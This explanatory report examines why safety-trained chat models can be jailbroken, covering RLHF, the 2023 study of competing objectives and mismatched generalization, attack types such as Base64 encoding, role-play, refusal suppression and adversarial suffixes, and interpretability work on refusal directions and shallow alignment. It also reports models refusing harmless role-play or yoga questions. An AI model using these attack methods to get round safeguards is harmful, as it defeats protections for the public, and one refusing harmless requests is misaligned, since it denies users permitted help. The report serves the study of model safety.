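# Why safety-trained chat models can be jailbroken, and whether better or more open models reduce the problem

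## How chat models are trained to refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak

Chat models are computer programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its release in November 2022, and they find new ones as developers patch those they learn of.

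### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for governments, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned much of what the text contained, including things its developer would rather it did not share. Developers filter the text beforehand, sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge, but much of that knowledge overlaps with ordinary chemistry, biology and programming, so removing too much makes the model less useful.

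A base model is trained to predict the next word of text such as web pages. This is a different task from following instructions, so the model has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Later chat models have largely followed the same steps.

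OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between the numbers for two answers corresponds to the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Finally, GPT-3 wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to favor answers that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked well for making models useful. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the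 original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The score is only a rough measure of what people want, though. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a model pushed hard towards a flawed score can exploit the flaws and produce nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts away from that of an earlier version. The earlier version stays fixed during training and is most often the one already trained to follow instructions, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A single setting controls the weight of the penalty. Training thus balances a high score against staying close to the earlier version, and the finished model retains most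 of what it learned in pretraining.

Nothing in these steps is specific to refusals. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder choice to later work. For their final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. They also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because the question required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. Developers who train a model to refuse still face this difficulty, since they have to decide which requests it should refuse without being able to see what the requests are for.

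Refusal training uses the same methods with different data. The developer adds example conversations in which the right answer is to decline, or rewards the model more for refusing a forbidden request than for answering it helpfully. This was standard practice by 2023. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained their models to refuse requests for harmful information, and cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

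A refusal is a learned pattern of response, like a polite tone or a habit of answering in lists. The forbidden knowledge is usually still in the model's weights. The examples used to train refusal cover a much narrower range of wordings and situations than the rest of the training text, so developers have to rely on the model to extend the habit to cases that the examples didn't include.

### The product around the model

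Most people use a chat model only through a hosted product, which runs on the company's computers and has other parts around the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company or a business customer places ahead of the user's first message, and it can forbid things that training did not. A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, screens requests or answers and can block them. The company also sets rules about who may hold an account and later reviews how people have used the service. Developers call this combination defence in depth, because they expect each layer to catch some of what the others miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the term to everything from training to monitoring after release.

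What a chat product refuses to do depends partly on the model's weights and partly on decisions about the product. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model.

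Classifiers can be effective. Anthropic reports that its first generation of one design cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But classifiers also miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. For Fable 5, the company accepted many more false positives than in any earlier release. A programmer whose routine debugging question is blocked has a motive to look for a way around the classifier, even without wanting anything dangerous.

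### What counts as a jailbreak

Researchers have tried to define the term so that they can count successes. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a changed version of a request for something the developer trained the model to avoid, in an attempt to get an on-topic response to the original request. They sort the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as an answer about bath bombs to a question about bombs. They do not grade the answers for accuracy, so a confident but useless reply counts as a success. The survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, uses nearly the same structure but has the judge compare the answer with the original harmful request, since the changed version may look nothing like it.

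Both definitions require a request that the model would normally refuse. If someone asks plainly for something dangerous and gets it, the cause is a gap in the refusal training or a permissive policy, not a jailbreak. A researcher who tests a jailbreak on requests that the model would have answered anyway will credit the method with successes it did not cause. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues filtered their larger test set down to 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. The distinction matters even more when assessing claims about loosening the rules. If a developer decides to permit something, getting the model to provide it no longer counts as a jailbreak, so the number of jailbreaks falls without the model becoming any harder to trick.

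Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. It means planting hostile text in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the two as separate steps of an attack, in which injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input and jailbreaking gets the model to do what its training or system prompt rules out. One planted text can do both, but an injected instruction to forward a file to a stranger may need no jailbreak, because forwarding files is part of an assistant's job. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but is more likely to be the victim in an injection.

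Published figures do not always separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The sentence before it is about prompt injection, so the figure can't safely be quoted as a success rate for jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks also differ greatly in what they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks unlock only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines "universal" a little differently, as the same added text working across many different requests, possibly in unrelated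 domains. This report uses the narrower sense, in which a universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. A headline about a "jailbroken" model could refer to any of these kinds, and a minor jailbreak may have produced nothing that a search engine would not.

### Existence, cost and demand

People arguing about jailbreaks often conflate three questions: whether a jailbreak exists for a given model, how hard it is to find, and how many people want one. Each question needs different evidence, and the answer to one can be almost useless for answering another.

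A single working example shows that a model can be jailbroken, but failed searches can't rule jailbreaks out. Developers don't expect their models to be free of them, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. The general reason, according to CNAS, is that a model learns the line between what to answer and what to refuse from a finite set of examples, so the line is approximate and will be wrong somewhere. If that is right, whether a jailbreak exists is the least interesting of the three questions, because the answer for every current model is very likely yes.

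The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies widely. It can be measured by the hours skilled people spend, the number of attempts they make, and how much they need to know. CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, and that in April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Neither figure shows how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. In one collaboration with the institute, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the others one at a time. Outsiders get none of this and would presumably need longer,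 although there are many more of them.

Attack success rate, the most common number in research papers, is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which a jailbreak gets a real answer. It reflects the attacker's effort only indirectly. Even a method that works only once in a hundred tries gives someone who can make a hundred independent tries about a 63% chance of at least one success. Xu and colleagues object that the single number also doesn't show whether an attack works again on a second run or transfers to other models.

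Finding a jailbreak takes much more effort than copying one, and a draft severity scale from Anthropic scores the two separately. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. "Ease of weaponization" is how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Public techniques become less effective as developers update their models and filters, but not always quickly. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests leading models against widely accessible jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several models fell short of its minimal standard, which requires only reasonable safeguards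 against a designated set of these jailbreaks. These results are better evidence of how hard it is to copy a jailbreak than the number of hours experts need to find one.

Of the questions about jailbreaking, how many people want to do it and why has the least evidence. User surveys would help, as would developers' logs of how many accounts try to get round a refusal and what they were asking for. Laboratory success rates don't measure demand. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. This shows that the interest is real and organised, but not how many people share it, because a group might have twenty members or two hundred thousand. Some members are curious, some want fiction that the model will not write, some are professionals tired of having harmless requests refused, and some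 intend harm, so looser rules would satisfy some of them much more than others.

### Two senses of openness, and two claims

"Openness" has two meanings in this debate. A company can loosen the rules in a product it still hosts, as Anthropic did when it changed the biology classifier on Fable 5 to block far fewer harmless requests. The company can still monitor how people use the product and tighten the rules later. A company can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The downloaded model comes with its refusal training, but the developer's account checks and later review no longer apply, and the new owner can choose not to run a classifier. The developer cannot recall the copies. Evidence about one kind of openness may therefore be of little use in judging the other.

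One claim is that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, because a model that better understands what a user is after should also be better at recognising a forbidden request in disguise. A fair test would compare how much effort it takes to jailbreak weaker and stronger models. This is difficult because stronger models usually also have newer refusal training and newer classifiers, which could explain any improvement. Greater capability could also make models easier to jailbreak, since a model that can follow more obscure instructions gives an attacker more ways to disguise a request. Partly for this reason, Wei and colleagues doubt that scale alone will solve the problem.

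The other claim is that openness makes jailbreaking unnecessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted roughly this in 2023 when he compared chat models with the iPhone. Because the claim is about demand, it could be true even if every model remained easy to jailbreak, provided that few people still had a reason to do it. For a hosted product, this depends on how much of the demand is for things the company would be willing to permit, since no plausible loosening of the rules would allow help with nerve agents. For a model with published weights, the claim is true but much less reassuring, because a user who can train the refusals out of the model doesn't need to trick it.

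## The 2023 study that named two causes of jailbreaks

Users had been sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks for more than half a year when Wei and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a general explanation of why such different tricks worked, in July 2023. They proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights and training data private, so the three researchers could not look inside the models for either weakness. Instead, they used the explanation to design new jailbreaks, reasoning that if these worked, that would be evidence for the explanation.

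### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text fluently, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use. A jailbreak can make them conflict by attaching a harmless-looking instruction to a forbidden request, so the model can't both follow the instruction and refuse in its usual way.

In one of the attacks, the added instruction told the model to begin its answer agreeably. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model follows this instruction because training penalised it for refusing harmless ones. Each piece of the answer depends on what the model has already written, so a refusal becomes very unlikely after an agreeable opening, because people in the text the model learned from rarely agree with enthusiasm and then decline. Another attack told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals. This made the model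 likelier to start answering, and once it had started, breaking off would have been an odd way to continue.

Many of the role-play jailbreaks popular at the time fit the same description. They gave the model a character to play and a dense set of rules for playing it, and following those rules conflicted with refusing.

### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization occurs because refusal training uses a narrow range of examples. In pretraining, a large model picks up skills nobody set out to teach it, such as reading simple ciphers or answering in unusual formats. If a forbidden request comes in a form the model can read but refusal training didn't cover, the model may answer it.

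The clearest case in the study was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. It is common enough online that GPT-4 and Claude had learned to read it. Their developers had probably not written refusals to requests in Base64, since hardly anyone would think to make a request that way. Wei and colleagues list many more disguises, including other encodings, translation, and replacing or splitting sensitive words.

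More varied refusal examples should help with mismatched generalization. They should help less with competing objectives, because that conflict comes from what the training rewards. The two causes overlap in practice. An instruction to begin the answer with certain words, for example, is also a kind of request that refusal training may not have covered, and a developer could add examples of it.

### What the experiments found

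The researchers tested 30 methods, including the unmodified request as a control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They started with 32 harmful requests. Half were the complete set of examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other half came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. It was hard to get the models to answer these requests, because developers had used similar examples to guide safety training. The researchers labelled all 2,970 outputs by hand.

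The table gives the share of the 32 requests on which some of the methods got an on-topic answer.

| Method | Weakness it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | none (control) | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening required | competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening required | none (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Usual refusal wording ruled out | competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
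| Same rules, reversed | none (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Best role-play from a sharing site | mainly competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination | both | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | both | 100% | 100% |

The controls are the best evidence for the explanation, because they keep the format of an attack and remove only the part that the explanation says makes it work. Reversing the rules about refusal wording reduced the number of requests GPT-4 answered from eight to none. The result for opening words is weaker, because the drop from 22% to 6% is a drop from only seven answers to two, out of 32 requests.

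Wei and colleagues had used these 32 requests to develop their attacks, which could have inflated the success rates. They therefore ran the top three methods on the 317 held-out requests, which GPT-4 had written and which they did not look at until they had collected the results. The best combination worked on 93% of these requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude, about the same as before. At least one of the three methods worked on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

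Every role-play attack on Claude failed, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request when the researchers put it inside the same role-play, so the training could block legitimate users too. Claude was still vulnerable to the other attack methods.

### Why the training goal leaves room for both

RLHF, as described earlier, balances a high score from the reward model against a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this goal as choosing the model π that maximises

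average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is a possible answer. The reward model's score for that answer is r(x,y). The model in training gives the answer with probability π(y|x), and the earlier version gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model in training has drifted from the earlier version. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the model in training gives, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty.

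This goal has an exact best solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all the answers to prompt x add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the goal is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the total is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that π equals π*.

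The best model therefore takes the earlier model's probability for each answer and raises or lowers it according to the answer's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large β keeps the model close to the earlier version, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers. As long as scores are finite and β is above zero, any answer the earlier model could give remains possible.

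Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can only comply or refuse. The earlier version complies with some forbidden request 60% of the time, so the odds of complying are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The reward model scores a refusal 5 points higher, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds by exp(−5), which is about 0.0067. The new odds are about 0.01, so the model complies about 1% of the time.

If someone rewords the request and the reward model no longer scores a refusal higher than compliance, the gap is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so training doesn't change how often the model complies. If the earlier version also complied with this wording 60% of the time, the trained model still does. This is a pure case of mismatched generalization, because the model has learned to refuse the original wording but not the new one.

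Competing objectives can affect the same calculation through the reward or through how likely the earlier version was to comply. An answer that follows an added instruction might earn 4 extra points, which narrows the gap in favour of refusing from 5 to 1 and raises compliance to about 36%. Or the instruction might leave the gap at 5 but make a refusal such an unnatural continuation that the earlier version would comply 99% of the time, or at odds of 99 to 1. The trained model would then still comply about 40% of the time, despite the large reward for refusing.

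Even at 1% compliance, 100 independent tries succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). A gap of 10 instead of 5 would cut compliance to about 0.007%, and 100 tries would then succeed less than 1% of the time. Under this formula, refusal training of this kind can't make a forbidden answer impossible, but how easy jailbreaks are depends on how large the gap is and how much of it remains when the request is reworded.

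Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) go further in *Mission Impossible*, proving that jailbreaks are unavoidable under certain assumptions. One is that an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by some fixed amount by changing the wording. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, since better training is meant to make such shifts smaller. They also blame the drift penalty for keeping the model close, on harmful requests, to an earlier version that was willing to give harmful answers. To test a remedy, they measured drift on those requests from how the earlier version responds when the prompt includes a reminder to behave safely. This lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one set of harmful requests and from 28% to 21% on another. The penalty does seem to contribute to the problem, but most of the successful attacks still worked after this change.

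The toy model leaves out a lot. Real training only approximates the best solution, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes of several common algorithms. The version of RLHF that Ouyang and colleagues settled on also rewarded the model for continuing to predict its pretraining text well, which further favours fluent continuation. Real answers can be partly helpful or wrong, and repeated attempts are rarely independent, because one that fails will often fail again for the same reason. A company that hosts the model may also notice if someone makes a hundred attempts.

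The most important omission is that the formula treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to refuse one wording changes how it responds to others. Refusals can spread to disguised versions of the same request, as the developer wants, or to harmless requests that look similar. How far they spread has to be tested in experiments, including later ones that examine the internals of open-weight models.

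### What still holds in recent tests

The individual tricks from 2023 now rarely work on the best-defended models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers, split-up text and role-play, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. In 2023, Base64 alone worked on 38% of the curated requests to Claude v1.3.

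The figures are not directly comparable. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer as harmful, which is a stricter test than being on topic. The attacks also went through the hosted service, so filters may have contributed to the low rates along with refusal training. Still, the stricter scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Attacks that adapt did much better in the same tests. When another AI model searched for wordings, guided by the target's replies, the success rate was 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. This fits mismatched generalization quite well, because developers can train a model on the disguises they know about, but a search can find wordings they missed.

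Skilled attackers still use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who were attacking deployed safeguards. The paper also examines the quality of jailbroken answers, which Wei and colleagues did not grade, and reports that leading models keep their capabilities when jailbroken.

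Smaller open-weight models remain much easier to fool, though most of their harmful answers are only partly harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The models gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 62% of disguised requests, compared with 8% of direct requests. Only 7% of the answers to disguised requests were fully harmful. A count of on-topic answers, like the one in the 2023 study, would probably include many of the partly harmful ones.

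Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran eleven known attacks on eight open-weight models. Unsafe answers rose from 11% without an attack to 19% with one, and role-play was still among the most effective approaches. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whatever they ask for. Claude v1.3 had similarly refused harmless role-play in 2023.

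Newer evidence also supports the two causes. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful continuations of some kinds of unfinished text. The refusals mostly failed to carry over to other kinds, and on most of these the model became more vulnerable than before. The paper's explanation, that refusing abruptly conflicts with the habit of continuing a text coherently, is close to competing objectives. Combinations of techniques also still seem to be stronger than single ones. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa report that one technique alone worked on an open-weight OpenAI model in one of seven categories of harm, and a combination worked in five, although they used only 70 prompts.

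### Whether greater capability helps

Wei and colleagues doubted that scale alone would solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which doesn't change with model size, and mismatched generalization could get worse as models learn to understand more kinds of disguised requests.

The researchers' main evidence came from Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it and gave on-topic answers to only 3% of the curated requests, compared with 34% for GPT-4. They expected the same pattern with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 couldn't read reliably but a later model might.

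However, GPT-3.5 Turbo was easier to jailbreak in other ways. The role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 worked on 97% of requests to the smaller model. Every curated request could be jailbroken by at least one method on both models, so the comparison doesn't show which was easier to jailbreak overall. But it shows that a more capable model can be vulnerable to a new kind of attack even as older kinds become less effective.

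The researchers also concluded that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". A filter built on a weaker model can't recognise a harmful request in a code that only the stronger model can read, and human reviewers may have the same difficulty. A capable model can also help attackers directly. When the researchers had Claude devise a way to disguise a request, it came up with Base64 again.

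I think a filter probably doesn't always need full parity with the model. A weak filter could block anything it can't read, though it would also refuse some people with innocent reasons for sending encoded text. This wouldn't work against a disguise that reads like ordinary prose, such as a story or a plausible professional question, so the argument for parity is much stronger in those cases.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on the more hopeful view of scale, that a model that understands more disguises will also see through them. OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the policies in writing before they answer. In the published example, o1 receives a request in ROT13 for help with avoiding the police. It can read the cipher, as the Berkeley researchers expected of a later model, but after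 decoding the message it recognizes that the user is trying to trick it and refuses.

In terms of the formula, decoding turns an unfamiliar wording, where the gap might be 0, into a familiar one, where it might be 5. OpenAI also reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, so it wasn't just refusing more often. The results come from the company's own tests, but they are a counterexample to the idea that new abilities mainly help attackers.

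Developers can also work on the gap directly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure to respond the same way when a request is reworded. The method pairs harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to refuse both. It should help most with disguises similar to those in the training pairs, so its benefit still depends on how far refusals spread to other disguises.

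Recognising a harmful request doesn't guarantee a refusal, either. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines open-weight models that developers had trained further on harmless reasoning problems, such as mathematics and code. The models answered fewer than 5% of a standard set of harmful requests before this training and between 60% and 95% afterwards. They could still recognise that the requests were harmful, but in many cases they reasoned their way into answering anyway, so better understanding would not have fixed the problem.

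Written reasoning may also change the outcome less often than it appears to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often stay strongly biased towards their initial decision, even when parts of their reasoning look like real deliberation.

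## Experiments on what refusal training changes inside a model

Wei and colleagues had to infer the causes of jailbreaks without seeing inside the models, but researchers with an open-weight model can observe and alter the calculations that lead to a refusal. Two papers from June 2024 did this. One found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and the other found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

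### One direction in the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the model adds to those numbers. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space defines a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, which measures how far the point lies along that direction. Researchers had already found directions that track the topic, language and sentiment of a text.

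In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at different points in the model to get a set of candidate directions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least. They repeated the process for 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

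A difference between averages is only a correlation, so the researchers then changed the activations to test whether the direction causes refusal. When they erased the direction while the models ran, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety model classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

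After the direction was erased, Llama 3 8B would still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, so the erasure did more than block certain phrases. It also had little effect on general ability. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. But every model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

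The result depended more on the system prompt for Llama 2. Without one, the altered 7B model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests on a standard test. With Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, it did so for only 23%, and the altered 70B model's rate dropped from 63% to 4%. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed with a system prompt, even when the researchers used Llama 2's. The Llama 2 models could apparently also refuse by following written instructions, without relying on the direction.

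Arditi and colleagues also examined how an ordinary jailbreak, the adversarial suffix, affects the refusal direction. This is a string of text, usually meaningless to a reader, that a computer search finds and an attacker adds to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally scored high on the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix made little difference. An adversarial suffix of the same length lowered the score to about that of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the words of the request, but with the adversarial suffix attached they drew mainly on the suffix. This plausibly explains how such suffixes work, but the researchers tested only one suffix on one small model.

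### How later work revised the single-direction account

More than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of directions that controlled refusal, with up to five dimensions.

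Several directions could still reflect one mechanism. Even two directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where erasing one left the strength of the others unchanged throughout the model, and they found several. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction they erased led to more harmful answers, and erasing four or more produced more of them than erasing the single direction found by averaging. This is good evidence of more than one mechanism, although the search used the same target answers for every direction and may have missed others.

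*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks a model can't perform. Each kind had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

Adding any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it mentioned the law or pointed out that the model isn't human. Adding a refusal direction therefore doesn't make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

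Erasing the directions gave more varied results. In Gemma 2 9B, erasing a direction taken from a single category undid at most about 14% of refusals in a mixed set, while erasing one taken from all 11 categories together undid 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with more specialised features around it. This leaves much of the 2024 finding intact, since one well-chosen direction has a large effect, but the evidence comes from only three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

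It was also unclear whether the original direction represented refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. They had also found it in four base models, where it was strong for harmful instructions and weak for harmless ones even without refusal training. Refusal training seems to have connected this existing signal to refusal.

Later experiments have separated harmfulness from refusal inside the model. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B the two directions differ most in the late layers, and the paper suggests that some successful jailbreaks exploit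 this difference.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still uses the original method, applying it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. But all these results come from open-weight models, mostly small ones, and the leading hosted models may be organised differently internally.

### Safety training that stops after the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. At each token of an answer, they gave both models the instruction and the answer so far, then measured how much the models' predictions for the next token differed. They used KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to penalise drift from the starting model.

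For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference between the chat model and the base model was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

A second experiment shows how much the opening words of an answer affect the rest. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85% to 1%. Neither model had received refusal training, but both had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on to decline. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely.

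In the reverse experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat received the start of a harmful answer. It produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given five tokens and in 57% when given 40. Without these tokens, it gave harmful answers to almost none of the same instructions.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples in which an answer starts helping with something dangerous and then refuses partway through. People who write example answers don't normally write them that way. In RLHF, the model learns from answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

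The RLHF formula supports this explanation. Suppose again that a refusal scores 5 points higher than a harmful answer and that β is 1. If the earlier version of the model recovers from a harmful opening only 0.1% of the time, the formula multiplies the odds of recovery by exp(5), or about 148, which raises the chance to about 13%. So even perfect training would leave most harmful openings uncorrected. Actual training would probably achieve less, because those openings almost never occur during training.

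The researchers proposed training the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

After this training, starting the model's reply with 40 tokens of a harmful answer worked in 4.5% of cases, down from 57%. The success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. Repeated sampling at different randomness settings produced harmful answers to 11% of the first test's instructions, down from 55%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a general helpfulness test dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

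The suffix results are the most informative, because the training examples contained no suffixes. Suffix attacks usually search for text that makes the model likely to start its reply by agreeing, and a model that can recover from such a start is harder to exploit. But nearly a fifth of the attacks still worked, so shallow training can't be the whole explanation.

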